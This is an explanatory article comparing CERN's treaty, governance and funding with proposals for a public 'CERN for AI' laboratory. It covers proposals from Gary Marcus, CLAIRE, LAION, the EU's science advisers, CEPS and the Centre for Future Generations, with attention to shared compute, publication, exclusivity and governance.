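# "CERN for AI": proposals for a shared public AI laboratory, and how they differ from an exclusive developer

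## What is CERN, and what powers does it have?

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed public laboratory for AI research, modeled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Scientists, open-source groups and politicians, most of them European, have called for one since the late 2010s. In the usual version, governments would jointly buy computing equipment that no university could afford, let outside researchers use it, and publish the results.

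The phrase "CERN for AI" has never had a settled meaning, though. Chatham House, the London policy institute, discusses it as an international centre for AI safety research, which might build no AI systems of its own. The European Commission has applied it to a programme of large data centres, which irritated Hoos and Irgens, board members of the European research network CAIRNE, who see little resemblance to CERN. A few plans go much further. Under one from 2023, known as MAGIC, a single international consortium would develop advanced AI and governments would forbid everyone else to do so. Someone who supports funding a shared facility might therefore be horrified by a plan with the same name that would create a world monopoly.

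A *shared laboratory* is a jointly funded facility that outside researchers may use, that publishes by default, and that leaves others free to build the same thing. An *exclusive developer* is the only body legally allowed to develop AI above some level. CERN's founding treaty makes it a shared laboratory.

### The Convention

Delegates from twelve states approved the text of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) at a conference in Paris, and it opened for signature on 1 July 1953. According to the conference record at Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's legal database, the states were Belgium, Denmark, France, West Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Yugoslavia. The treaty could take effect only after seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as host, and those states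 together had to contribute at least 75 per cent of the budget. It came into force on 29 September 1954. According to Hoos and Irgens, Europe was losing its best scientists to the United States, and no single European country could match American or Soviet spending.

Article II limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". Despite the "nuclear" in its name, CERN studies high-energy particles and cosmic rays, not reactors or bombs. The same article bars it from work for military requirements and obliges it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or make them generally available some other way. The article makes no exception for CERN's own results, even for commercial secrecy or findings that somebody might consider dangerous. Member states promise to help scientists and technical information move between countries, but Article III allows each state to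 withhold anything whose release it considers contrary to its security.

One clause requires CERN's laboratories to cooperate with the national laboratories of member states and, so far as CERN's aims allow, to avoid duplicating research already under way there. This puts the duty to avoid duplication on CERN, whereas an exclusive developer would require everyone else to stay out of its field.

### Votes and money

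The Council, CERN's governing body, consists of up to two delegates from each member state. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one speaks for the government and the other for the country's scientists, and the pair share a single vote. How many votes a decision needs depends on what the Council is deciding:

| Decision | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary business | Simple majority of states present and voting |
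| The budget | Two thirds of states present and voting |
| A new research programme, the choice or dismissal of a Director-General, the scale of contributions, the expulsion of a member | Two thirds of all member states |
| Admission of a new member state | All member states |
| An amendment to the Convention | Written acceptance by all member states |

CERN now has 25 member states, so a two-thirds majority of all member states is 17. In practice, the Council tries to get close to unanimity before it votes. The Director-General, whom the Council usually appoints for five years, runs the laboratory. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

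Each member state's contribution is based on its national income, averaged over the three latest years with statistics. For 2026 CERN set Germany's share at 20.4 per cent, or about CHF 252 million, the United Kingdom's at 15.1 per cent and France's at 13.0 per cent. Estonia pays 0.17 per cent, about CHF 2 million. Each state has one vote, although Germany pays more than a hundred times as much as Estonia. A state whose debt exceeds what it owes for the current year and the one before loses its vote until it pays, unless two thirds of the members decide that the cause was beyond its control.

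Chatham House credits this structure with ensuring that no single member can abuse its position. That is true of the Council, but the size of a state's contribution matters in the Finance Committee, which advises the Council on budgets. Each state has one representative on the committee, but a recommendation needs the support of a simple majority of states that together pay at least 51 per cent of all contributions, according to the cover sheet of CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026). The four largest contributors, Germany, the United Kingdom, France and Italy, account for 58 per cent on the 2026 scale, so together they could block a recommendation that the other 21 states all wanted. They could not outvote those 21 in the Council, which has the final word, but a Council that overrode its four main funders would put the next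 year's income at considerable risk.

According to CERN's accounts, that income came to CHF 1,438 million in 2025. The member states supplied CHF 1,228 million, or 85 per cent. Associate members, which pay less and have fewer rights, added CHF 41 million. The European Union gave CHF 10 million, less than 1 per cent of the total, and donations made up about 1 per cent.

### Who gets to use the machines

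According to the appendices to the same report, CERN had the equivalent of 2,575 full-time staff, 1,235 fellows and graduates on fixed terms, and 12,639 users at the end of 2025. The users, who outnumber staff by nearly five to one, are scientists who keep their jobs at a university or institute elsewhere. They come to Geneva, or log in from home, to run experiments on equipment that CERN's staff design, build and maintain. According to CERN's *Our People*, the users in 2017 were of 110 nationalities and came from institutes in more than 70 countries, so a researcher's country need not be a member.

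A group that wants to use a particle accelerator proposes an experiment, and other scientists judge it. The Scientific Policy Committee advises the Council on the overall programme. Its members are researchers elected by their peers and appointed by the Council for scientific eminence, regardless of nationality, and some come from non-member states. The Convention does not give states a quota of machine time in return for their contributions. After approval, a group planning a large experiment spends years building its own detector. One group, SHiP, now includes 42 institutes from 18 countries. It will look for particles that interact very weakly with ordinary matter and expects to start recording physics data in 2032.

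Smaller projects get time on an existing beam. In 2025, the ISOLDE facility, which makes beams of radioactive atoms, served 50 experiments. Companies can apply too, at least for some purposes. For example, CERN invited scientific and commercial users to apply for time in 2026 at a facility for testing whether electronics can survive radiation in space.

CERN also makes its data available to the scientific community. It now stores more than an exabyte (a million terabytes), and the experiments at its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), recorded 252 petabytes of raw data in 2025. No single computer centre could process all that, so institutes in many countries pledge machines to a common network, the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which handles about 1.5 million computing jobs a day. The team that built a detector works on its data first, and wider release comes later. Publication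 is routine, and CERN (2026) counts more than 160,000 scientific and technical publications from research at the laboratory between 1989 and 2024.

### Russia since 2022

Openness on this scale still depends on the member governments, which chose to end CERN's cooperation with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia had been an observer, never a member state, so it could attend Council meetings but not vote. Its institutes worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement that renewed automatically every five years. CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that in spring 2023 the experimental teams decided to leave the names of Russian institutes off the author lists of their papers. In December 2023 the Council chose to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse.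 CERN (2023) announced that all relations with Belarusian institutions would end on 27 June 2024 and with Russian ones on 30 November 2024.

The break applied to institutions, so a Russian physicist with a post at a German university, for example, could carry on. Even so, Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* (2024) reported CERN's estimate that about 500 scientists with links to Russian institutes would be affected. The Council also made a much-disputed exception, keeping in force its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow, which is an international organisation in its own right. The restrictions the Council adopted in March 2022 remain in place, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*.

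Chatham House reads the 2022 suspension as a sign that the Council can protect CERN against the actions of individual states. The episode also shows that exclusion is the most the Council can do to anyone. It barred a country's institutes from CERN, but it had no means of stopping them from doing particle physics at home and did not try.

### What CERN cannot do

CERN is not a *regulator*, a body with legal power to license, inspect or stop other developers, because none of the Convention's twenty articles gives it authority over a laboratory it does not run. It cannot, for example, shut down another laboratory's collider. It has little more power over its own members. The Council can suspend the vote of a state in arrears and, by a two-thirds vote, expel a state that breaks its obligations. If two members disagree about what the Convention means and the Council cannot settle the dispute,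 it goes to the International Court of Justice. A member can also give notice and leave at the end of the following financial year.

Countries have built colliders without seeking CERN's permission. Fermilab, near Chicago, ran the world's most powerful one, the Tevatron, until CERN's LHC overtook it. KEK, in the Japanese city of Tsukuba, runs an electron–positron collider, as does the Institute of High Energy Physics in Beijing. DESY, in Hamburg, operated a collider until 2007, although Germany was, and still is, CERN's largest funder. The United States began digging a tunnel in Texas for a collider that would have been more powerful than the LHC, but Congress cancelled the project in 1993 because of its cost. CERN had no say in the decision to start the project or the decision to cancel it.

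Relations between these laboratories are mostly friendly. CERN is supplying the giant cooling vessels for a neutrino detector in South Dakota and equipment for neutrino experiments in Japan. American and Japanese laboratories are building magnets for the next version of the LHC.

The LHC is nonetheless the only machine of its kind, a 27-kilometre ring of superconducting magnets, and physicists who want proton collisions at the highest energies have to go to Geneva for them. This is *physical concentration*, meaning that one site holds equipment nobody else has, although others are free to build it. Hoos and Irgens list it among CERN's strengths because it brings talent, money and infrastructure together in one place. A *legal exclusive right* would instead make it unlawful for anyone else to build such a machine, even if they had the money.

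The LHC remains unique because it is so expensive, and the expense is becoming a problem for CERN too. Its proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, would cost about €16 billion. In 2024 Germany's research ministry said publicly that it could not afford its expected share of €4–5 billion, according to Research Professional News' *After Germany lambasts plan from Europe's nuclear research organisation*. In May 2026 the Council asked CERN's management to seek funding and political support so that the Council can decide by 2028 whether to build, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). If it decides not to, another country may build the larger machine, and research would then concentrate there. A legal monopoly would be harder to end because it lasts until lawmakers repeal it, and somebody has to enforce it in the meantime.

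### Some AI terms

In AI, *compute* is the computing power that developers use to train or run models. Most of it comes from *accelerators*, which are specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and are unrelated to CERN's particle accelerators.

Developers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and runs them for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40 per cent of full speed. The training run then comes to

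10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

Laws and proposals that single out the most powerful models often use a threshold in FLOP, because a regulator can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and the length of the training run without understanding what the model can do.

Training produces the *model weights*, the numbers that the model has learned, which are stored as an ordinary but very large computer file. Anyone who has the file can run or alter the model with far less compute than the original training took. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*. A *fully open* model also comes with its training data and code, so others can study how its makers produced it and, if they have the compute, repeat the training.

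### Four tests

CERN's constitution suggests four questions to put to any body that claims its name.

1. **Does it pool compute?** Several governments or institutions have to pay for equipment that researchers outside the body can use. CERN does this with particle accelerators, and through the LHC grid it does it with ordinary computers too.
2. **Does it publish by default?** CERN must, under Article II. For an AI laboratory the question needs a follow-up, because it could publish every paper and still keep its weights to itself.
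3. **Does it hold an exclusive right to develop?** The way to find out is to ask whether a rival with enough money would break the law by building the same thing. A rival to CERN would not.
4. **Does it regulate others?** CERN has no power to license, inspect or stop anyone.

A proposal can partly pass the first two tests, for example by opening its machines only to members or by publishing after a delay. There is much less room for compromise on whether the laboratory has an exclusive right, and this is usually where proposals differ from CERN.

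The last two questions are also separate from each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites around the world but does not build power stations. An exclusive developer needs someone to enforce its monopoly, but national police and customs officers could do that without the developer inspecting anyone.

### CERN's own use of AI

CERN also uses AI, but this does not make it a "CERN for AI", although readers could easily get that impression from headlines that mention both. On 15 October 2026 CERN and Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models, signed a statement of intent to build what they call a Large Physics Model. They plan to train it on billions of simulated proton collisions.

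When protons collide in the LHC today, a chain of specialised programs turns the detectors' electrical signals into a list of particles. The partners hope that one model can learn the whole chain, and that physicists can also use it to flag unexpected signals and compare designs for future detectors. The work is urgent partly because the number of collisions will rise tenfold after an upgrade that CERN expects to finish around 2030.

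According to Constantin (2026), in *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics*, neither side gave a budget or a timeline. CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the aim was AI that could serve the whole physics community "and be shared", but the announcement contains no commitment to release the weights. The partners say the work could later help other sciences. For now it is a particle physics project with a company as partner, and it gives linguists or biologists no additional access to compute for training models.

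## What have scientists and open-source groups asked for?

AI researchers have called for a CERN for AI since 2017. None of their main proposals would give the laboratory an exclusive right to develop AI or the power to license or stop anyone else, and in both respects they resemble the real CERN. They differ much more over compute, publication and what the laboratory would work on.

### Gary Marcus's two proposals

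The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made one of the earliest proposals in a 2017 op-ed for The New York Times. Marcus had worked on AI at a university and at his own start-up, which Uber bought, and he thought neither setting would produce a machine that understood what it read. Such a machine would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge and infer what the writer had left unsaid. He thought each of these tasks was a lifetime's work for a single university laboratory. Companies had the money, but they spent it on placing advertisements and screening videos.

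Marcus envied the physicists at CERN, who had thousands of colleagues and billions of dollars and shared their results with the world. By comparison, OpenAI had about 50 staff at the time. He proposed an international mission to teach machines to read, which would make AI a public good.

Marcus's plan would pool scientists and money, but he did not ask for compute. He doubted that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, could produce real understanding by finding patterns in huge amounts of data. Companies then used deep learning on a far larger scale to build models that read very well, and most later proposals made accelerator chips one of their main requests.

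Later accounts of Marcus's proposal differ from his original op-ed. Stix (2021), in a survey of European AI policy, lists the plan as a pan-European organisation with support from most EU member states. The op-ed calls for an international organisation and never mentions the EU. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, Marcus recalled in October 2023 that his focus in 2017 had been medicine, but the op-ed mentions medicine only as something that better AI might one day advance.

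By 2023 Marcus was also promoting a different kind of body. That April, he and Reuel wrote an op-ed for The Economist, *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*. They were worried about misinformation and cybercrime, and wanted a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency with guidance from governments, large technology companies, academics and others. Its job, Marcus wrote in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, would be to find "governance and technical solutions" that promote safe and peaceful AI.

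The 2017 mission would have built something companies were neglecting, whereas the agency would deal with the risks of what companies had built since. Those companies would help to guide the agency, although no company has a seat on CERN's Council. The agency might own no compute. It also comes closer to a regulator than any other proposal here, because Marcus argued before the US Senate in May 2023 for licensing, audits and safety reviews before release. But the agency's definition includes no legal powers, and in October 2023 Marcus still treated a CERN for AI and global governance as separate ideas, and supported both.

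### CLAIRE and the central site

CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories now called CAIRNE, has campaigned the longest for a "CERN for AI". According to CLAIRE's *AI made in Europe* (2023), 600 researchers launched the plan in June 2018, and more than 2,100 AI experts supported it within ninety days. Nine EU governments later expressed support.

*A European Vision for AI*, the founding text by Hoos, Irgens and Slusallek, proposed a network of existing laboratories around a new central hub. The hub would have robotics laboratories, test sites for driverless transport and farming, a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe, and a computer centre CLAIRE described as "Google-scale". It would employ programmers and technicians but no permanent researchers. Scientists would visit for a limited time, much as CERN's users do, so the hub would not drain staff from the laboratories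 around it.

Hoos and colleagues thought AI research relied less than CERN's on a single experimental facility, so they called CLAIRE the distributed "CERN for AI". They also wanted much closer collaboration with industry than at CERN, and expected industry to help fund CLAIRE alongside the EU and national governments. Total funding would be in the same range as CERN's budget for at least ten years.

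From the start, CLAIRE competed with ELLIS, a European laboratory that another group of prominent researchers proposed in 2018. Stix describes ELLIS as concentrating on machine learning. CLAIRE insisted on covering all of AI, including reasoning, planning and robotics, because it expected future systems to combine several techniques.

CLAIRE asked for much more in June 2023, after ChatGPT appeared. It blamed Europe's weak position on years of modest grants to scattered projects and called for AI infrastructure that the public would own and operate. CLAIRE compared the situation with the race to sequence the human genome in the 1990s, when governments paid for a massive public effort so that one company, Celera Genomics, would not control the knowledge. The genome project is a good precedent for a shared laboratory, rather than an exclusive developer, because governments never banned Celera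 from sequencing.

In November 2023, CLAIRE and the robotics association euRobotics asked for about €100 billion of public money between 2024 and 2029 in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence*. They calculated that this would come each year to 12 times CERN's annual budget and 73 per cent of NASA's. In return, Europeans would have trustworthy alternatives to foreign generative AI, such as ChatGPT, by the end of the decade. The plan kept the hub and the network, so the central site would be for the machines and the people who run them, and most researchers would still work at their home institutions most of the time.

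Wim Naudé, an economist, called the request a "public subsidy lifeline" for a mediocre industry and described CLAIRE and euRobotics as lobbying organisations. He has a point about the sum, which had risen in five years from roughly CERN's annual budget to twelve times that. The proposal gives a goal and a total but doesn't break down how the laboratory would spend €16.7 billion a year.

CLAIRE's proposal also has a weaker commitment to publication than CERN. CLAIRE wanted state-of-the-art AI to be "available broadly and publicly", but its 2023 texts contain no promise to release model weights or training data. A public laboratory could meet that aim by selling access to a closed model, as companies do.

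### CAIRNE's six features of CERN

By early 2026 the campaigners were complaining that the European Commission had taken their phrase for other programmes. To show what they thought was missing, Hoos and Irgens listed six features that CAIRNE credits for CERN's success:

1. Governments created CERN by treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and stable finances.
2. No company, single country or outside organisation controls it, and it is "only publicly funded".
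3. Each member state sends both a scientist and a political delegate to the governing body.
4. The treaty makes funding substantial and long-term, so projects can outlast governments.
5. Talent, money and infrastructure are together in one place.
6. Scientists come from all over Europe for a time and take home what they learn.

The second feature is wrong as a description of CERN's funding. Donations made up about 1 per cent of CERN's income in 2025, and that December CERN announced that private donors had pledged about €860 million towards the Future Circular Collider, roughly 5 per cent of its estimated cost. The donors included the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund belonging to Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel.

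CERN can accept such gifts and remain independent because its Convention gives votes only to member states. A similar gift to an AI laboratory would be more awkward. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, which has no stake in proton collisions but would have a strong interest in what a public AI laboratory published. CAIRNE's insistence on public money therefore makes more sense as advice for AI than as a description of CERN. It is also a change from CLAIRE's original plan, which relied on contributions from industry.

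Members are free to leave CERN, so the treaty alone can't guarantee decades of funding. Governments have kept paying because they still want what CERN does.

CAIRNE now wants a coalition of EU members and like-minded countries to found the laboratory without waiting for the Commission. *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the university association CESAER, describes the aim as a single research centre with a treaty and public governance. CLAIRE used the word "distributed" with pride in 2018, but one of its complaints now is that EU investment in compute is distributed.

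### LAION's petition

The most open of the proposals came from LAION, a German association best known for the dataset behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. On 29 March 2023, its *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and other willing countries to build a supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it, and elected institutions in the participating countries would oversee it.

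The facility would have ten times as many accelerators as the laboratory in the earlier training example, so it could perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. LAION wanted the facility to be able to train frontier models, which most scientists could otherwise study only through a company's interface.

Under LAION's proposal, anyone could download the models, and researchers would also get the training data. Schuhmann and colleagues argued that without the data, nobody outside a company can find out what a model has learned or how it works. Small businesses and public authorities could adapt the models while keeping full control of the weights and their own data. LAION's proposal passes the first two tests more clearly than any of the others. It also goes further than CERN on publication, since CERN's experimental teams work on their data for some time before releasing them.

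The facility would also include AI safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those of biological laboratories. Leading experts could do high-risk work there and design countermeasures against developments that, by broad scientific consensus, would cause serious harm. Elected institutions would write the laboratories' rules, so LAION's facility would be regulated but would not regulate anyone else.

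The comparison to a high-security biological laboratory fits badly with the rest of the plan, because such a laboratory protects the public by keeping pathogens inside, and model weights can't be contained once people have downloaded them. LAION also wanted safety research results to be public. The petition doesn't specify who would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, or whether anyone could.

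LAION was also responding to an open letter that had just called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Schuhmann and colleagues called the idea "understandable but untenable". They argued that companies and states would carry on in secret while public researchers lost the ability to check advanced systems for dangers. The harsher version on the petition site, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), calls a pause "misguided" and names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as the monopoly to escape.

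The worry about secrecy is reasonable, since a pause works only if somebody can verify it. The worry about public researchers is less convincing, because the letter would have left them free to study GPT-4 and every other existing model, and none of them could afford to train anything larger. But a pause would have temporarily stopped LAION's proposed facility from training models beyond GPT-4. Supporters of a CERN for AI disagreed about the letter, which Marcus had endorsed.

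Open Future, a group that campaigns for public digital infrastructure, welcomed the petition in a 2023 commentary, *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission*, because it gave governments something to do besides regulating companies. LAION collected only 3,627 signatures before the petition closed on 28 June 2023. openPetition lists it as failed, and the organisers never submitted it to the governments it addressed.

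### Proposals since 2024

In July 2023, Margrethe Vestager, then a vice-president of the European Commission, asked its Group of Chief Scientific Advisors how Europe could use AI in research. The group's report, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU* (2024), recommended a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS). According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism (2024), which includes the group, this publicly funded institute would give researchers in every discipline extensive compute, cloud storage and training. A European AI in science council would accompany it.

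The advisers also wanted specialised tools, such as AI research assistants, and transparent public models that would let other scientists reproduce results. They did not set a budget. According to Science|Business' *EU science advisers back call for a 'CERN for AI'* (2024), a Commission source thought the most likely route was a pilot within the EU's existing research programme, followed by expansion from 2028.

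Europe's intergovernmental research organisations, including CERN, later took up the idea of a council. In EMBL's *A European Strategy for AI in Science* (2025), they offered their expertise to a pan-European AI research council that would keep research transparent and beneficial to the public. Such a council could coordinate and fund work without running a laboratory.

A manifesto from the University of Bologna proposes something smaller than CLAIRE's moonshot. Tremolada reports in *What will the European Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence look like?* that the Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi and the physicist Pierluigi Contucci brought together researchers who wanted a compact, independent public centre, devoted as much to theory as to applications. Signatories include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, the mathematician Cédric Villani and Bernhard Schölkopf, who had helped to propose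 ELLIS in 2018. The centre would share its computing infrastructure and work with companies under transparent rules, but its foundation would be "human capital". Tremolada asks who would pay for it. The proposal is closer to Marcus's in 2017 than to LAION's.

### Are the proposals compatible?

*Towards a European Large-Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, 2024), a paper for the Brussels think tank CEPS, compares six European proposals, including CLAIRE's, the science advisers' and a €10 billion plan for an open European language model in three sizes, the smallest of which would run on a phone. Renda suggests merging them into one programme to develop trustworthy AI for science, industry and public services by 2035. It would cost €100–120 billion over seven years, with money from the EU, member states and private foundations.

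The merger works partly because the objective is so broad. In 2019 Renda rejected a narrower mission on AI because he could find "no single, easily specified set of milestones" for it. To deal with this, the 2024 paper proposes a portfolio, in which managers with wide discretion would fund several lines of research and see which succeeded. That is a sensible way to spend money under uncertainty, but it is unlike the LHC, which physicists designed with particular discoveries in mind. CLAIRE and euRobotics had promised trustworthy generative AI for the same €100 billion, but Renda doubts that generative AI can be made trustworthy enough and suggests that other techniques, such as automated reasoning, may be necessary.

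| Proposal | Main task | Shared compute | Publication | Site | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's mission (2017) | Machines that read | Not specified | Results shared | Not specified | International |
| Marcus and Reuel's agency (2023) | AI safety and governance | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Global |
| LAION petition (2023) | Open frontier models, safety research | At least 100,000 accelerators | Models and training data | One facility | EU, US, UK, Canada, Australia, others |
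| CLAIRE moonshot (2023) | European generative AI | Large, no figure | Broad access, no promise on weights | Central hub with a network | Europe, perhaps Canada, Japan and the US |
| EDIRAS (2024) | AI tools for scientists | Extensive, no figure | Transparent public models | Distributed | Europe |
| CEPS plan (2024) | AI for science, industry and public services | Yes, no figure | Results as a public good | Distributed | EU, with outside partners |
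| Bologna manifesto | Theory and applications | Yes, no figure | Not specified | Compact centre | Europe |

The sharpest argument has been between Holger Hoos of CLAIRE and the Commission's advisers. Science|Business reports that Hoos was "thrilled" to see the idea gaining support but found EDIRAS too narrow, because manufacturing and public administration need AI as much as science does. Vestager replied, in effect, that science was a better use of the energy than asking a chatbot to plan dinner. A Commission official added that Europe should find areas where it could lead rather than copy American language models.

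They also disagreed about whether the institute should be in one place. Nicole Grobert, who chaired the advisers, said a distributed institute would include every part of Europe and that a single location was outdated now that people work from home. Kimmo Koski, whose organisation manages the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, pointed out that most CERN scientists work elsewhere anyway. Hoos wanted a visible focal point with supercomputers used only for AI, and feared that the Commission could create a distributed institute cheaply by renaming existing programmes. The advisers later repeated that they had recommended a distributed institute, according to European Interest's *How an AI institute is designed really matters, science advisors say*.

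This second dispute depends largely on the first. Training a frontier model normally requires tens of thousands of accelerators, connected so closely that they work as one machine, which favours a single site or very few. A biologist running a protein model needs far less computing power and can use a computer in another country. Grobert's remark about home working is true of the scientists, but it doesn't settle where to put the chips. Koski's point has the same limit. CERN's users can live anywhere precisely because the collider is in one place. Member states would also struggle to agree on a central location because AI is so sensitive, a Commission source told Science|Business.

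The proposals also differ on which countries should join. LAION and Marcus looked beyond Europe, and so does ICAIN, a decentralised network for sharing compute, data and talent. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists ICAIN as another "CERN for AI". Chatham House suggests that an international centre could negotiate access to the most advanced systems so that researchers could compare their safety and biases. This would be harder if the centre left out the United States, where several of the leading developers are. CLAIRE aims to make Europe less dependent on those companies, which is a reason to start with Europeans. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* takes a middle course, starting with European countries and Canada and allowing others to join in tiers.

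Most of the European plans promise both openness and sovereignty, which partly conflict. With an open-weight model, a Danish hospital could stop relying on its American supplier and run the model on its own computers. But American and Chinese companies could also download the model and improve their products at European taxpayers' expense. LAION accepted this and wanted the models to be available to companies worldwide. CLAIRE speaks of putting critical technology "under European democratic control", which would be difficult to reconcile with releasing the weights to everyone. CERN has faced less of this conflict because rivals gain little commercial advantage from its papers on the Higgs boson.

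## How would a European laboratory be run and paid for?

Most campaigners for a CERN for AI have proposed a goal and a sum of money and left the details for later. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, tried to supply those details. Its *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, estimated in September 2024 what a European laboratory would have to buy and how much it would cost. In January 2025 the same team published *Building CERN for AI*, a blueprint for the laboratory's research, governance, membership and legal form.

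Between the two reports, Reddel and Pataki complained in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that earlier proposals had focused narrowly on AI for scientists and universities. That criticism is unfair to CLAIRE and LAION, which both wanted large models for general use. But neither had explained who would choose the research or hire the director.

### What the laboratory would work on

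The laboratory's mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up useful applications. General-purpose AI can handle many different tasks without retraining, as chatbots do. "Trustworthy" here mainly means reliable and safe enough for use in a hospital or a power grid, with workings that people can inspect.

Juijn and colleagues did not want Europe to compete with American companies by using the same methods, because those companies had years of confidential experience and would continue to have better computers. The companies also tended to copy one another and had neglected other approaches, so a public laboratory could try several of these in three to ten parallel programmes. One candidate was AI that combines neural networks with formal logic. Another was AI with a mathematical guarantee that it stays within set limits, which the British research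 agency ARIA was already funding with £59 million.

A third candidate is mechanistic interpretability, which traces the patterns inside a model that produce its behaviour. This field was hardly neglected, since the report's own example of progress came from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers had learned to manipulate the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude, and the company then released a version that tried to steer every conversation towards the bridge.

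The blueprint divides the work into four areas:

| Area | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Make general-purpose AI more reliable and easier to understand | Tools for mapping what a neural network does |
| Scaling | Apply promising methods to large models and datasets | A large model for sectors that need accountability |
| Applied | Build systems that are ready for the market | Software to run a continental power grid on renewables alone |
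| Hardware | Design chips and sensors | Tamper-resistant chips that help to verify responsible use |

The Centre for Future Generations proposes spending at least 25 per cent of the compute and staff budget on foundational programmes, because funding tends to shift towards work that produces quick results. This minimum is low, since it is only an equal share among four areas and would let the laboratory spend the rest on large models, products and hardware. CERN's Convention, by contrast, limits CERN to fundamental research.

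Every programme would also have to be ambitious enough that the laboratory would be worth its cost even if only one programme in ten succeeded. Each would have to take on work that companies and universities were unlikely to do by themselves.

### From proposal to programme

The laboratory would choose and run research using ARPA's method rather than CERN's. ARPA, now called DARPA, is the American defence department's agency for high-risk research, and it created the forerunner of the internet. It gives programme directors money and a great deal of freedom for a fixed period. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended the model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. Europe has funded little research this way. The EU's main scheme for early-stage technology had €256 million in 2024, while DARPA had $4.1 billion.

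Suppose a computer scientist wants to build AI that finds and repairs weaknesses in hospital software. She can answer an open call or apply to lead work on the problem if the laboratory has already chosen it. If her application succeeds, she becomes a Programme Director on probation.

The laboratory's Director of Research chooses a panel of independent experts suited to the subject, and she spends the next three months refining her plan with them. She has to set out her strategy, the compute and money she needs, and the milestones at which reviewers can judge her progress. The panel then recommends whether to go ahead, and the laboratory's leaders decide. ARIA puts its programme directors through a similar process.

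The leaders then choose a security level. This programme would go into the upper tier, because AI that finds weaknesses could help an attacker as much as a hospital. The work would almost certainly go to an in-house team at a secure central site. Juijn and colleagues wanted the upper tier to withstand criminal gangs and disloyal employees from the start, and eventually to withstand most routine operations by the best state hackers. Few employees would have access to the model weights, and the laboratory would occasionally test the staff's integrity.

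A programme on battery materials would more likely go into the lower tier and run as a distributed network. Its director would award grants to universities and companies around Europe and coordinate their work. Some harmless programmes would still need an in-house team. Training a large model, for example, takes people who work closely together for years. Technical staff called Systems Engineers would look across all programmes for overlaps and practical uses. Each programme would end after five to seven years, and the laboratory would usually release the results or license them to companies.

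Having both kinds of programme also makes the politics easier, because only one country can host the central site but many could share the distributed work. The weakness is that the leaders have to judge at the start how dangerous the research is. A network studying how models reason might discover in its third year a reliable way to make them misbehave, and by then a dozen universities would have the code.

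### Who would be in charge

Each member country would nominate one political representative to a Member Representative Board, subject to a supermajority vote. Each country sends both a government delegate and a scientist to CERN's Council, but the Centre for Future Generations would leave scientists off this board. It argues that AI is now so political that a neutral-looking board would only encourage governments to use their influence behind the scenes.

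Votes would depend partly on how much each country had invested, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. This would make the board more like CERN's Finance Committee than its Council. The European Commission might have a tie-breaking seat. Germany would probably find it easier to put in several billion euros on these terms, but small countries would have less protection.

The board would appoint and dismiss the Executive Director, set the terms of membership and approve the most important decisions about training and releasing models. It would receive a quarterly report but have no say in daily business. It would not distribute research money, because countries might favour projects that helped their own industries. Five directors would run the laboratory, and they could not add another layer of management without the board's permission.

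Two groups of outside experts would advise the board. The Mission Alignment Board would check whether the laboratory was keeping to its purpose and publish parts of its audits without interference from management. Its members would propose their own successors, subject to approval by the member countries. This would keep experience in the group but could still make it insular. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on which models to enlarge or release, and audit the safety and security rules. Both groups could warn the member countries but not overrule them. The blueprint also includes a plan for tightening these arrangements as AI becomes more capable.

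The laboratory would have full and partial members. Full members would vote and have access to upper-tier work. Partial members would pay much less and see only the less sensitive research. CERN also has associate members, but none of its research is secret. The founders would be countries from the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada.

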